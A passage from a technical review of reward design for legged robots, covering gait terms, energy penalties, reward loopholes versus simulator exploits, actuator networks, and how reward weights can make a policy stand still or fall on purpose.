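| 0.25 | in the air | swings at 1 m/s without touching | 0 |
| 0.25 | in the air | brushes the ground with 10 N | −0.63 |
| 0.25 | in the air | stands with 300 N | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | planted | stands still with 300 N | 0 |
| 0.75 | planted | slides at 0.3 m/s | −0.16 |
| 0.75 | planted | swings at 1 m/s | −0.86 |

The formula heavily penalizes touching the ground in swing but only lightly penalizes slow sliding in stance. Siekmann and colleagues let each $I$ change gradually at the boundary between phases, so a foot that lands slightly early incurs only part of the penalty. They found that this made learning more stable.

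The formula does not reward a foot for pushing on the ground, so a foot could stay still in the air during its stance phase without penalty. But when two feet are half a cycle apart, only one at a time can carry load without penalty, and the robot falls unless that foot takes its weight.

An offset of half a cycle between the feet gives walking or running, an offset of zero gives hopping, and values in between give a gallop. A longer swing turns walking into running. If each foot swings for 40% of the cycle, both are on the ground for 20% of it, and if each swings for 60%, both are in the air for 20%. Skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two.

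The policy receives the clock as an input, along with the share of the cycle that each phase takes. Without these, the same posture would earn different rewards at different moments for no reason that the policy could detect. Joint angles remain free, which makes the timetable much looser than a recorded motion to copy. (Some engineers treat the timing as a constraint instead of a reward term.)

Siekmann and colleagues trained the biped Cassie to walk, run, hop and skip, and deployed the policies on the real robot. Each policy took 24 to 36 hours to train. Training a single policy for several gaits was harder. When both the offsets and the phase lengths varied in training, the robot sometimes walked lopsidedly when it should have hopped, or blended several gaits. They fixed this by adding reward terms, including one that penalises distance between the feet when the robot is commanded to hop.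 A single policy could then stand, walk, run, gallop and hop, and it ran down five stairs without any sensor to detect them.

### Gait parameters as commands

A gait schedule written into the reward normally fixes one way of walking until the next training run. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) extends the idea of a commanded gait to a Unitree Go1. The operator sets eight numbers while the robot walks: three timing offsets between the feet, stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and foot swing height. In training, the program picks these numbers at random and rewards the policy for matching them. A trot has offsets of (0.5, 0, 0) and a pace has offsets of (0, 0, 0.5). The stepping frequency ranges from 1.5 to 4 Hz.

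To keep the extra terms from interfering with the task, Margolis and Agrawal use the Raibert heuristic, an old rule from legged robotics that computes where a foot should land from the body's speed and the step timing. Rewarding a constant distance between left and right feet instead would penalise fast turns, in which the feet have to move sideways relative to each other. The two authors also multiply the task reward by an exponential of the penalties rather than subtracting the penalties from it. Heavy penalties then shrink the reward but never make it negative, so the robot cannot gain by ending an episode early.

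The policy was trained only on flat ground and compared in simulation with a baseline that had the same reward without the gait terms. The table shows mechanical power and the share of a ten-second episode that the robots survived on platforms up to 16 cm high.

| Gait | Power at 1 m/s (W) | Power at 3 m/s (W) | Survival on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 24 | 98 | 88% |
| Pace | 25 | 99 | 87% |
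| Pronk | 43 | 112 | 82% |
| Bound | 39 | 127 | 82% |
| No gait terms | 35 | 102 | 83% |

At 1 m/s, the trot used about 30% less power than the baseline. At 3 m/s, the 4-watt difference was smaller than the spread in either result. Survival improved by only a few percentage points, although raising the foot swing helped further. The gain in versatility was clearer. After the operator changed the settings, the real Go1 crawled under a bar 22 cm above the ground and climbed stairs that were not in its training. No single setting worked everywhere. A low stepping frequency failed in a sprint on slippery ground, but the stairs required a low frequency and a high swing.

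Issa and colleagues replace the human operator with an upper policy that chooses eleven gait parameters every half second. A lower policy, trained as in *Walk These Ways*, commands the joints fifty times a second. The upper policy earns reward for low energy use, smooth gait changes and good performance by the lower policy. On the Unitree AlienGo, a larger quadruped, the upper policy learned to pace at low speed, walk with four separate footfalls at moderate speed and trot at higher speed.

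Efficiency here is measured by cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed. On a simulated Go1 moving at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, Issa and colleagues report 0.38, against 0.68 for the trot from *Walk These Ways*. Adaptive Energy Regularization, a 2025 method that trains one policy with an energy reward and no gait parameters, also scored 0.68. Below 0.5 m/s, that simpler method was better, at 0.57 against 0.76. When Issa and colleagues removed the energy reward from the upper policy, AlienGo's cost of transport on flat ground rose more than tenfold at every speed. Evidently the lower policy can also carry out very wasteful gaits, so the gait still has to be chosen well.

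### Gaits that nobody asked for

The argument against these terms is that robots may find suitable gaits without them. Rudin and colleagues' quadrupeds always trotted, although nothing in the reward or the actions was specific to any gait.

However, the reward favored some gaits over others. Its nine terms include penalties on vertical speed, pitching and rolling. A pronk throws the body up and down, a bound pitches it, and a pace tends to roll it from side to side, so a trot is probably penalized least of the four gaits. A trot may also be easy to discover, because Margolis and Agrawal found that pronking and trotting were easier to learn than pacing and bounding. Cassie, by contrast, walked only with the added term for standing on one foot. Even that term does not specify the stepping frequency or the length of each step.

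The strongest results for emergence come from Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. Their reward for the Unitree A1 has few parts:

$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,\lvert v_x - v^* \rvert - v_y^2 - \omega_z^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot{q}$$

Here $v^*$ is the target speed. The first term is a bonus for staying upright, the next three penalise wrong speed, sideways drift and turning, and the last penalises mechanical power summed over the motors. A robot that stands still receives zero reward, because the bonus cancels the speed penalty. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, with the same coefficients, and compared them in simulation with a model-based controller with pre-programmed gaits.

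| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre | Energy per metre, model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Four-beat walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, airborne about half the time | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The same footfall patterns appeared on the real A1. If the energy figures are in joules, the trotting robot used about 40 watts and the energy term subtracted 1.6 from its reward, less than a tenth of its bonus of 18. A fairly small penalty was enough to determine the gait. It also made several other terms unnecessary, as torque, foot slip, joint speed and changes in action all fell during training without separate penalties. The model-based controller did not optimise for energy and was still only 3% worse at 1.5 m/s, which makes the advantage over it less impressive.

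Terrain as well as energy shaped these gaits, because Fu and colleagues trained on uneven ground instead of using a foot-clearance reward. When they trained one policy on a range of speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where that wastes energy. They had to train separate experts first and then teach a single policy to imitate them. A policy can also learn gait changes from recordings of a dog, without relying on energy to produce them.

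### Reliability, rough ground and lost legs

A prescribed gait makes the result of training more predictable. On the platforms, Margolis and Agrawal's baseline without gait terms varied more across three training runs than the prescribed gaits did. Its turning score had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with at most 0.01 for the prescribed gaits. Three runs are few, but an engineer who expects to retrain and redeploy the policy would value that consistency.

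On flat ground, the baseline followed commands slightly better, especially when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time. Holding the trot to 2 Hz also made high speeds harder to reach.

On rough ground, a reward that enforces a gait timetable can penalise a sensible reaction. A foot that hits a rock halfway through its swing carries load when the timetable requires it to be in the air. When Fu and colleagues sent the A1 across rocks and loose planks, its steps became irregular, and on the planks its footfalls had no fixed period. Yet in the platform test, the trotting and pacing policies did slightly better than the baseline with no timetable. Both had trained on flat ground, where a timetable never conflicts with an obstacle, so the result does not settle how much a timetable would hinder a policy that learns on rocks. It does suggest that swing height can matter more on steps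 than the freedom to depart from the timetable.

Losing a leg is a clearer case. A trot supports the body on two diagonal pairs in turn, so if one leg fails, every second beat has only one working leg under it. Zhong and colleagues therefore avoid enforcing fixed pairs on their fault-tolerant Go2. They instead regulate foot placement and contacts, and reward the robot for moving the healthy foot opposite the damaged leg towards the body's midline. With one joint completely disabled, the robot survived 81% of simulated trials on average, against 29% for an earlier controller. Zhong and colleagues did not test the gait terms separately, so most of that gain may come from other parts of the system, such as the network that detects the fault.

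In the work of Zhu and colleagues, Spot handles a missing support leg in the opposite way, by switching between two prescribed gaits, trotting and three-legged bouncing, without stopping. This works because the controller has information about which leg is busy, which it would not get if a motor broke.

### Whether an energy penalty is a style term

An energy penalty is a regularisation term by its formula, which contains nothing about feet or timing. But its effect makes it at least partly a style term, because in Fu and colleagues' experiments it helped determine whether the robot walked, trotted or bounced. Efficiency is also part of the task if the operator needs the battery to last.

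Designers also choose what counts as energy. Suppose a motor absorbs 10 watts while braking a falling leg. Fu and colleagues' formula subtracts those 10 watts from the total, as if the robot recovered them. Margolis and Agrawal count them as zero, and Issa and colleagues count them as 10 watts spent. Zhong and colleagues square the power of each joint, which gives 100. These formulas favour different ways of landing, so "minimise energy" means different things in different papers.

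The gaits that emerged also differed. At low speed, AlienGo paced, whereas the A1 walked with four separate footfalls, possibly because AlienGo's lower policy had been trained mainly on two-beat gaits. The test speeds can explain why AlienGo did not bounce. Biologists compare gaits across body sizes by the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is hip height. The A1 bounced at a Froude number of 1.11. AlienGo, with its hips at about 0.51 m, would reach that value at about 2.4 m/s, but Issa and colleagues tested it only up to 2.0 m/s.

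An energy penalty also needs tuning. Issa and colleagues trained AlienGo with a version of Adaptive Energy Regularization at a weight of 0.5, and the robot sank into a crouch, with too little torque to hold itself up. The smaller Go1 had been stable with weights up to 1.0. Their own system gives the energy reward only to the upper policy, which chooses the gait, and leaves the lower policy with the hand-written terms that keep the robot standing and stepping on time.

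## What robots do when a term is missing

A robot may drag a leg, hop when it should roll or shake its feet against the floor because no reward term penalises that behaviour. Similar behaviour can arise when training fails to reach a better solution, and some strange movement needs no repair. Since the right repair depends on the cause, a test that distinguishes these cases is useful.

### A test for exploits

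Let $J_{\text{sim}}$ be the total discounted reward that a behaviour earns in the simulator, and $J_{\text{real}}$ the total that the same formula would give on the physical robot. Call the behaviour that training produced $b$ and the one the designer wanted $w$. If the designer rejects $b$ and

$$J_{\text{sim}}(b) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(w),$$

then $b$ is an exploit. More training will not remove it, because the algorithm has already found what it was looking for. The full test also asks what would happen on the real robot.

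| Kind of behaviour | Reward in the simulator | Reward on the real robot | Designer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward loophole (an exploit) | $b$ earns at least as much as $w$ | $b$ earns at least as much as $w$ | Rejected |
| Simulator exploit | $b$ earns at least as much as $w$ | $b$ earns less than $w$ | Rejected |
| Poor local optimum | $b$ earns less than $w$ | Does not matter | Rejected |
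| Harmless oddity | Does not matter | Does not matter | Accepted |

A poor local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would earn more.

Papers rarely report how much reward the wanted behaviour would have earned, so readers often have to guess the cause of a fault from its repair. For example, Rudin and colleagues saw their quadrupeds drag their legs and hold their bodies at extreme heights. Both faults look like reward loopholes because the reward has no term against either, but the team removed them by tuning the existing weights. The paper does not say which weights. If the dragging policy earned less than a clean trot would have, it was a poor local optimum rather than a loophole. Idealised motors are an unlikely cause for ANYmal, because its simulator already used a neural network to reproduce the real motors' torque.

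### Loopholes in the reward

The cause is clearer in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, where the Unitree Go1's calf links scraped along the ground when it walked backwards in earlier training attempts. A reward for velocity and foot timing hardly changes when a calf touches the floor, in simulation or in reality, so the scraping probably came from a loophole in the reward. Penalizing calf contact (weight 1) and thigh contact (weight 10) stopped the scraping and made the robot more stable.

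The Go1's joints also hit their position limits, but only for single time steps. The fix was a penalty with a weight of 100 for each joint at its limit. The weight is large because the fault is so brief. If one joint hits its limit once a second, it does so in one step out of fifty, so a weight of 1 would lower the average reward by only 0.02 per step. A weight of 100 lowers it by 2, compared with the 20 points per step that the velocity and gait terms can add.

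Rewards for jumping can have a different loophole. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of humanoid legs to jump on the spot. One reward term, with a weight of 150, is highest at a target height of 0.275 m. Another, with a weight of 120, rewards upward speed at take-off and rises linearly up to 1.0 m/s. A hop with a take-off speed of 0.5 m/s would therefore earn roughly half as much from that term as one at 1.0 m/s, although it lifts the body by only 1.3 cm and lasts a tenth of a second. Unless the program rewards take-off speed only at the proper moment, the robot could fit many such hops into the four-second cycle meant for one jump.

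Wu and colleagues added a penalty during the standing phase "to prevent spurious small hops". They don't say whether the robot had made such hops or they only expected it to.

Engineers can miss a loophole in the reward if they only count falls. *SKATER* (2026) trains a humanoid on roller skates to move by swizzles, in which both skates stay on the ground and glide apart and together again. The researchers removed reward terms one at a time and trained each version five times. Without the term for left-right symmetry, the robot survived more episodes than with the full reward. But it shuffled, barely lifting its feet, and it turned less accurately and used energy less efficiently. Without the term against axial slip, it lifted its skates as if it were stepping.

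Some reward terms protect the robot from damage rather than improve how its gait looks. The humanoid in *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) had a learned style reward but also needed hand-written terms for foot height and stumbling. When the researchers left out either term, the robot moved faster and hit the ground with force spikes that could break the hardware. With all the terms included, it took gentler steps at about 1.9 gait cycles per second, close to a person's normal rhythm.

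### Stuck in a poor local optimum

The robot modelled on TARS, which rocked on the spot when a reward for spin dominated, is harder to classify because changing the reward alone never made it roll properly, according to *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*. Locking the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, so that the legs formed the spokes of a wheel, solved the problem.

Locking a joint only removes options, so the unlocked robot could have rolled the same way. It was either stuck in a poor local optimum, if rolling would have earned more than rocking, or exploiting a loophole, if rocking earned more. The paper reports neither total. However, a rocking body turns back about as far as it turns forward, so a reward for spin in one direction would average out to roughly zero. The formula therefore probably rewarded spin in both directions, and subtracting backward spin might have removed the incentive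 to rock.

When the heading reward dominated, the same robot hopped like a frog. The paper lists this hop both as a failure and as a newly discovered gait. Either label is fair, since the hop did take the robot towards its goal and counts as a failure only because the designers wanted rolling. Both behaviours occurred only in simulation.

Obstacles can also trap training in a poor local optimum. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with only the usual exponential velocity reward moved cautiously and never crossed the obstacles. Because that reward is nearly flat for large velocity errors, a robot stopped at the edge of a gap gains almost nothing by creeping forward, while a failed attempt can end the episode. Crossing would earn much more, but the robot has to succeed by chance before training can reinforce it. A common remedy is to reward the robot for reaching a position on the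 far side, but this system could not do so because it does not track the robot's position.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a humanoid that begins training under tilted gravity, which acts like a gentle downhill slope. When commanded to walk backwards, but not forward or sideways, the robot repeatedly hopped with both feet off the ground instead of stepping. The researchers added a penalty for having both feet in the air and phased it out along with the tilt. A temporary penalty makes sense if the hopping was a poor local optimum or a side effect of the tilt. If hopping earned more reward than stepping even without the tilt, training would favor it again once the penalty was gone.

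### Odd but acceptable

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the quadruped ANYmal learned a high-speed trot with long airborne phases of unequal length. Animals do not commonly move like this, and the team suspects that the gait is one of several nearly optimal solutions. The real robot reached 1.5 m/s with it, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s. A reward term for symmetry might have made the gait look better, but the robot did not need one to reach that speed.

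Rudin and colleagues found something similar on slopes steeper than 25 degrees, which their simulated robots could no longer climb but often managed to slide down.

The Unitree Go2-W is a quadruped with wheels for feet, so it can roll or step. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds two reward terms, one based on leg effort and one that penalises trembling in the actions with the same kind of three-step formula as Zhong and colleagues use. With both terms, the robot learned to lift its feet. When the researchers removed both, it rolled instead in all three training runs. When they removed only the trembling term, the robot rolled in one run and training collapsed in the other two. Whether rolling is a problem depends on where the robot will work, since it is sensible on a smooth floor but less useful for climbing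 stairs. Neither term explicitly rewards stepping, so an engineer could easily lose the stepping gait while adjusting something else.

### How vibrating feet can move a simulated robot

Escontrela and colleagues describe a more extreme case. They trained a simulated Unitree A1 with rewards only for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and it moved by shaking its feet violently against the ground. Its average speed stayed within 0.02 m/s of the command at four speeds from 0.4 to 1.6 m/s, and the hand-tuned reward did better only at the lowest of these. Because the reward had no term for energy use, nothing penalized the vibration for using several times as much energy as the gait trained with the hand-tuned reward.

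Escontrela and colleagues blame inaccurate simulator dynamics but don't explain the mechanism. Basic mechanics suggests a possible one. Suppose a 12 kg robot stands on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and its policy runs at 30 Hz, as theirs did.

1. The policy reverses its joint targets at every step. Each foot gets 33 milliseconds to move backwards relative to the body and 33 milliseconds to move forwards. If the PD controller has a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, a jump of 0.5 radian in a target changes the torque by 10 newton-metres. An idealised motor delivers that change immediately.
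2. The lower legs are light compared with the body, so the feet can reverse direction within a few milliseconds.
3. The legs press down during the backward stroke and unload the feet during the forward stroke. With a stiff contact model, the force under a foot can go from nothing to its full value in one physics step. If the feet press with twice the robot's weight for half the cycle and with nothing for the other half, the average equals the robot's weight. The body bounces by less than 3 mm.
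4. Friction cannot exceed the load multiplied by the friction coefficient. The feet can push the robot forwards with up to 188 newtons during the loaded stroke, while the unloaded stroke does not hold it back. The average over the cycle is up to 94 newtons, which is as much as any gait could get from this floor.
5. At a steady 1 m/s, each stroke moves a foot by only 33 mm relative to the body. All four feet stay underneath the robot, the body hardly tilts, and the velocity error remains small.

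Vibration may also be easier to learn than walking. An untrained robot already jitters from the exploration noise in its actions. If some of that jitter pushes the robot forwards, the algorithm can reinforce it straight away. Walking requires the legs to work together over a much longer period.

Real hardware makes both the sudden load and the sudden torque harder to achieve. Rubber feet compress and legs flex. If they give way by 3 mm under load, a foot coming down at 0.2 m/s needs 15 milliseconds to reach full load, almost half of its stroke. Motors also respond late. If a motor starts to respond after 10 milliseconds and then approaches the new torque with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the torque points the wrong way for about 17 milliseconds after each reversal, or half the stroke. In a walk with strokes of 250 milliseconds, the same lag takes up only 7% of the stroke.

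A policy could learn to send its commands early if the simulator included a constant delay, but not if it included none. A varying delay is harder to anticipate.

Escontrela and colleagues considered the vibration too violent to try on a real A1, so whether it would move the robot is unknown, though toys with bristles for feet move in roughly this way. If the real robot could keep up its speed by vibrating, the behaviour would be a reward loophole by the test above, and a perfect simulator would not remove it.

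### Penalising the behaviour

The most direct repair is to subtract reward for the unwanted movement. Joint acceleration distinguishes vibration from walking particularly well. On a leg 0.3 m long, a 33 mm stroke swings a joint about 0.055 radian to either side. If all twelve joints do this fifteen times a second, the sum of their squared accelerations averages about 1.4 million. With Isaac Lab's weight for ANYmal, the penalty is 0.36, nearly a quarter of the maximum tracking reward. The penalty for a moderate trot is about 0.003.

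The torque penalty is much less useful here. Twelve joints at 10 newton-metres each would reduce the reward by 0.012, less than the reduction the robot might incur while standing in a crouch.

Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison a hand-tuned reward that penalises acceleration, torque, abrupt actions and large contact forces, among other things. It suppressed the vibration, but they removed all the style terms at once, so the experiment does not show which were necessary.

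Penalties are quick to add and work against loopholes as well as simulator exploits. But they leave the simulator's error in place, so the policy may find another way to exploit it. A penalty heavy enough to prevent every such exploit can also make standing still the best option. Even so, researchers who try to avoid hand-written terms sometimes keep a few to prevent exploits. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) aims to minimize manual design in its reward, but includes two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics".

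### Correcting the simulator

The alternative is to make the simulated motors behave like the real ones. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, whose joints contain a spring between the motor and the leg. They moved the real robot's feet up and down in sine waves at 1 to 25 Hz, disturbed it by hand and recorded the joints' positions, speeds and torques. Recording twelve joints for under four minutes gave more than a million samples.

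They then trained a small network, called an actuator network, to predict a joint's torque. Its inputs are the joint's speed and its distance from the target, each taken at the current moment and at 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. The history matters because the motor's internal state, which the sensors cannot measure, depends on what happened just before. On recordings held out of training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, against 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, able to deliver any torque instantly. On movements produced by the finished walking policies, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74 newton-metres.

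The team used the same procedure to train policies with three motor models: an ideal motor, the actuator network, and an analytical model that combined the motor's own control code with measured and hand-tuned values. On the real ANYmal, the policies trained with the ideal and analytical models shook their limbs violently and fell before completing a single step. The policy trained with the actuator network walked for five minutes without a failure. Its average speed was off by 2.2%, only 1.1 percentage points more than in simulation.

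This is strong evidence for correcting the simulator, since the reward stayed the same. The analytical model's failure is especially informative, because the team had spent more than a week tuning it. But the two failed policies were not necessarily exploiting anything. They may have walked quite normally in the simulator and started to shake only on the robot, probably because of delays, as Hwangbo and colleagues suggest. The PD formula shows how that can happen. If the controller acts on measurements that are late by a short time $\delta$, its torque is approximately

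$$\tau \approx K_p\,(q^* - q) - (K_d - K_p\,\delta)\,\dot{q}.$$

The delay reduces the damping. With the gains used on ANYmal ($K_p = 50$ and $K_d = 0.1$), the damping in this formula reaches zero at a delay of 2 milliseconds. With a longer delay, the controller adds energy to every oscillation, and joint friction or the policy's corrections have to remove it. A policy trained with an ideal motor has never had to make such corrections.

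Actuator networks have limitations too. Hwangbo and colleagues found that if the recordings did not cover a wide range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training. They also kept a penalty on abrupt actions, partly because measurements 10 milliseconds apart can miss very fast movements. Running the networks took about half of the total simulation time in their set-up.

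The method also requires torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement with an Unsupervised Actuator Net. As *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) explains, the network is trained by reinforcement learning. It outputs torques in the simulator, and its reward increases as the simulated joints more closely follow a recording of the real ones. In effect, it learns how much of the commanded torque is lost to friction in the gears.

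Fey and colleagues trained their robot to lift, throw and drag objects, with goals such as throwing a ball as far as possible. Such a goal has no natural upper limit, so any error that makes a simulated motor too strong directly increases the reward. They report that the corrected motor model reduces this kind of reward hacking. Some tuning remains, though, because the network's own reward includes a smoothness term. The 2026 paper covers tests of 200 combinations of settings, including reward weights, to compare the method fairly.

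Developers of other robots give similar accounts. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* reports significant problems in moving policies to the real Go1 before its simulator included an actuator network. Menlo's *Reward Design*, an undated page by the developers of the humanoid Asimov, says that changing the reward alone did not make their walking policy work on the robot. The policy became usable only after they brought the simulated motors, timing and sensor inputs closer to the hardware. The page gives no measurements and does not indicate which correction mattered most, but its account agrees with the controlled comparison on ANYmal.

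Better motor models do not close loopholes in the reward. A robot that scrapes its calf on the floor, or makes a tiny hop that counts as a jump, would earn the same reward in a perfect simulator. Rudin and colleagues used an actuator network for ANYmal but still had to tune the reward weights to stop the robot from dragging its legs. The Go1 needed both its motor model and its contact penalties. Hwangbo and colleagues spent about two days tuning the cost terms for walking and about a week on those for getting up after a fall, mainly because hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts were difficult to express as formulas. Menlo also kept penalties for self-collision, stumbling and landing with a force above about 350 newtons.

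## What goes wrong when the weights are off

A reward can contain every term it needs and still favour the wrong behaviour if the weights are badly chosen. A robot may learn to stand still when it should walk, or to fall over at the start of every episode. An engineer can predict both faults from the reward formulas.

### Standing still

Under the reward of Rudin and colleagues, a quadruped commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s without turning earns 58% of the possible tracking reward by standing still. Its speed error is 0.5 m/s, for which the tracking kernel returns $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and it earns the full 0.5 for not turning, which gives 0.87 out of 1.5. The penalties subtract almost nothing because the body neither bounces nor rocks, the joint targets stay constant, and the air-time term is zero for feet that never leave the ground. If each joint exerts 10 newton-metres to hold the robot up, the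 torque penalty is 0.024.

Walking well earns more than this, but a beginner risks a fall with every attempt. Let $w$ be the average reward per step while the robot walks, and $p$ the probability that it falls at any given step. The expected discounted sum of rewards is then

$$V = \frac{w}{1 - \gamma\,(1 - p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still has a discounted return of 87. If walking earns 1.4 per step after penalties, its return is 140 for a robot that never falls, but only 70 for one that falls once in 100 steps on average. The returns from walking and standing still are equal at about 160 steps between falls, or 3.2 seconds. A robot that cannot yet walk that long without falling gets a higher return by standing still, and training may converge to that behavior.

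The incentive to stand still is stronger at low commanded speeds. A motionless robot earns 85% of the maximum reward when the commanded speed is 0.25 m/s and 35% when it is 1.0 m/s.

A narrower kernel lowers the reward for standing still, but it can also remove the signal that gets the robot moving. Another option is to drop the kernel. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) trained the small quadruped Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a reward equal to its speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed. The table compares this capped reward with kernels of different widths (the width is the number that divides the squared error). All figures are shares of the full speed reward.

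| Speed reward | Standing still, command 0.5 m/s | Gain from the first 0.1 m/s, command 0.5 m/s | Gain from the first 0.1 m/s, command 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, width 1 | 78% | 7% | 8% |
| Kernel, width 0.25 | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| Kernel, width 0.15 | 19% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Kernel, width 0.0625 | 2% | 6% | almost 0 |
| Capped speed | 0 | 20% | 10% |

Reducing the width from 0.25 to 0.0625 nearly eliminates the reward for standing still. But a robot commanded to walk at 1.0 m/s then earns almost no reward for its first slow steps, so it needs slower commands to learn from. The capped reward avoids both problems, but it ignores sideways drift and turning. Chane-Sane and colleagues also report that maximising it alone pushes the robot beyond what its hardware can do. They prevent this with constraints, which are limits that the training algorithm handles separately from the reward.

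A plain penalty on the squared error also gives no credit for standing still. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used one with a weight of 10 for the quadruped Raibo, so a motionless robot loses 2.5 at a commanded 0.5 m/s. When they switched to an exponential kernel, the tracking error fell by 26% and torque use rose by 19%. They attribute the better tracking to the kernel's steeper slope near zero error, but at equal weights the slopes there are almost the same, because $\exp(-e^2)$ is approximately $1 - e^2$ when $e$ is small. Most of the difference probably comes from a change in the weights. They also raised the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03, which more than tripled the weight of tracking relative to torque.

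The same fault appears in tasks with no speed command. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) trains a quadruped to step on a series of targets. The reward includes terms for keeping feet on targets already reached, for not slipping and for smooth actions, and a robot that stays in one place can get the full reward from all three. To prevent this, another term rewards the robot for letting its built-in stepping rhythm enter the swing phase. This term grows with the frequency of the rhythm, which the policy controls, so a very slow rhythm earns little.

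The problem returned when Coholich and colleagues added a planner that chooses the next targets by the reward the walking policy is predicted to earn from them. The easiest targets to hit are directly under the robot's feet, so the planner would have made it step in place. They had to add a separate term for progress in the desired direction.

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes training the quadruped ANYmal-D and the biped TRON1 to reach a goal position. A robot that stays 4 m from the goal, the average starting distance, still earns a fifth of the position reward. The researchers therefore also reward movement towards the goal at 0.3 to 2 m/s. The episode ends with a penalty if the robot moves less than 0.5 m in five seconds while more than 1 m from the goal.

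### Falling on purpose

Heavy penalties can make the total reward negative, and then a robot can improve its score by ending the episode early. Suppose a robot that stays up receives −0.05 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times (-0.05) = \frac{-0.05}{1 - 0.99} = -5.$$

A robot that falls immediately receives no further rewards or penalties, so its total is about zero. Unless the fall carries a penalty of more than 5, falling gives a higher total than staying up. The robot might have earned a positive reward after learning to walk, but a policy that always falls at once doesn't generate the experience needed to learn.

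Published rewards can easily become negative. Zhu and colleagues give their Spot robot at most 10.5 per step for following velocity commands, before multiplication by the time step, and penalise the squared error in body tilt and height with a weight of 120. A tilt error of 0.3 radian (17 degrees) therefore reduces the reward by 10.8, which is more than the robot can earn for following commands. Episodes begin with random roll and pitch of up to 0.5 radian, so many must start with a negative reward. Spot learned to walk anyway, presumably because straightening the body makes the reward positive again within a few steps.

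One remedy is a survival bonus, a constant $b$ added at every step the robot stays up. With the same discount factor, it adds $100b$ to the value of never falling, so a bonus of 0.05 just cancels the −5 in the example. The bonus doesn't change the ranking of behaviours that never fall, because all of them receive it. The energy-based reward of Fu and colleagues includes such a bonus.

However, a survival bonus can strengthen the incentive to stand still during learning. In the earlier example, walking became worthwhile once the robot could stay up for 3.2 seconds on average. A bonus of 1 per step raises that threshold to about 7 seconds, because a fall now also forfeits the bonus for the remaining steps.

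The alternative is a termination penalty, a single deduction when the robot falls. It too makes a policy early in training more cautious. In the same example, a penalty of 50 would raise the break-even time from 3.2 to about 5 seconds.

Termination penalties are hard to compare between papers because programs treat the time step differently. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to a framework for training legged robots, suggests termination weights between −1 and −10. The framework multiplies every weight, including this one, by the time step, so at fifty steps per second a weight of −10 deducts only 0.2 for a fall. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues also multiply their weights by the time step, 0.02 seconds, but they list the termination weight as −10 divided by the time step. The two operations cancel, so a fall deducts the full 10.

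One can judge whether a penalty is large enough only when the other terms are on the same scale. If the −0.05 in the example is the figure before multiplication, staying up is worth −0.1, and a deduction of 0.2 is enough. If it is the figure after multiplication, staying up is worth −5, and 0.2 is far too little. Expressing the penalty as time can help. With tracking weights of 1 and 0.5, a deduction of 0.2 equals the reward for about 0.13 seconds of perfect tracking. In the reward of Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, the deduction of 10 equals two seconds of reward for moving towards the goal.

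They apply the same penalty to faults other than falling, such as a hard landing. An episode ends if a thigh accelerates too sharply while its foot is on the ground. They take the thresholds, 60 m/s² and 100 m/s², from measurements of dogs and humans, and report that these worked without adjustment. Both robots learned to absorb or avoid impacts.

### Clipping the total at zero

LeggedGym-Ex also has an option to clip the reward, which replaces a negative total with zero. Staying up is then never worse than falling, so the robot has no incentive to end an episode early. The framework leaves the termination penalty out of the clipped sum. Otherwise, a fall would reduce the reward by at most the positive reward of the final step.

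The disadvantage of clipping the total reward at zero is that further faults go unpenalized once the sum reaches zero. If a robot earns 0.4 for tracking and loses 0.5 to penalties, its clipped reward is zero, and it stays zero if the penalties rise to 5. Reducing the penalties from 5 to 0.5 also leaves the reward at zero, so the algorithm receives no signal that the robot is improving. This matters most early in training, when movements are rough and penalties are large.

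Clipping also weakens penalties for brief events, because the program clips each step separately. Suppose a robot earns 1.5 per step and receives a penalty of 10 for a hard landing once every 25 steps. The landings lower the average reward by 0.4 per step without clipping, but by only 0.06 with it, because each landing can then cancel only the 1.5 earned in that step.

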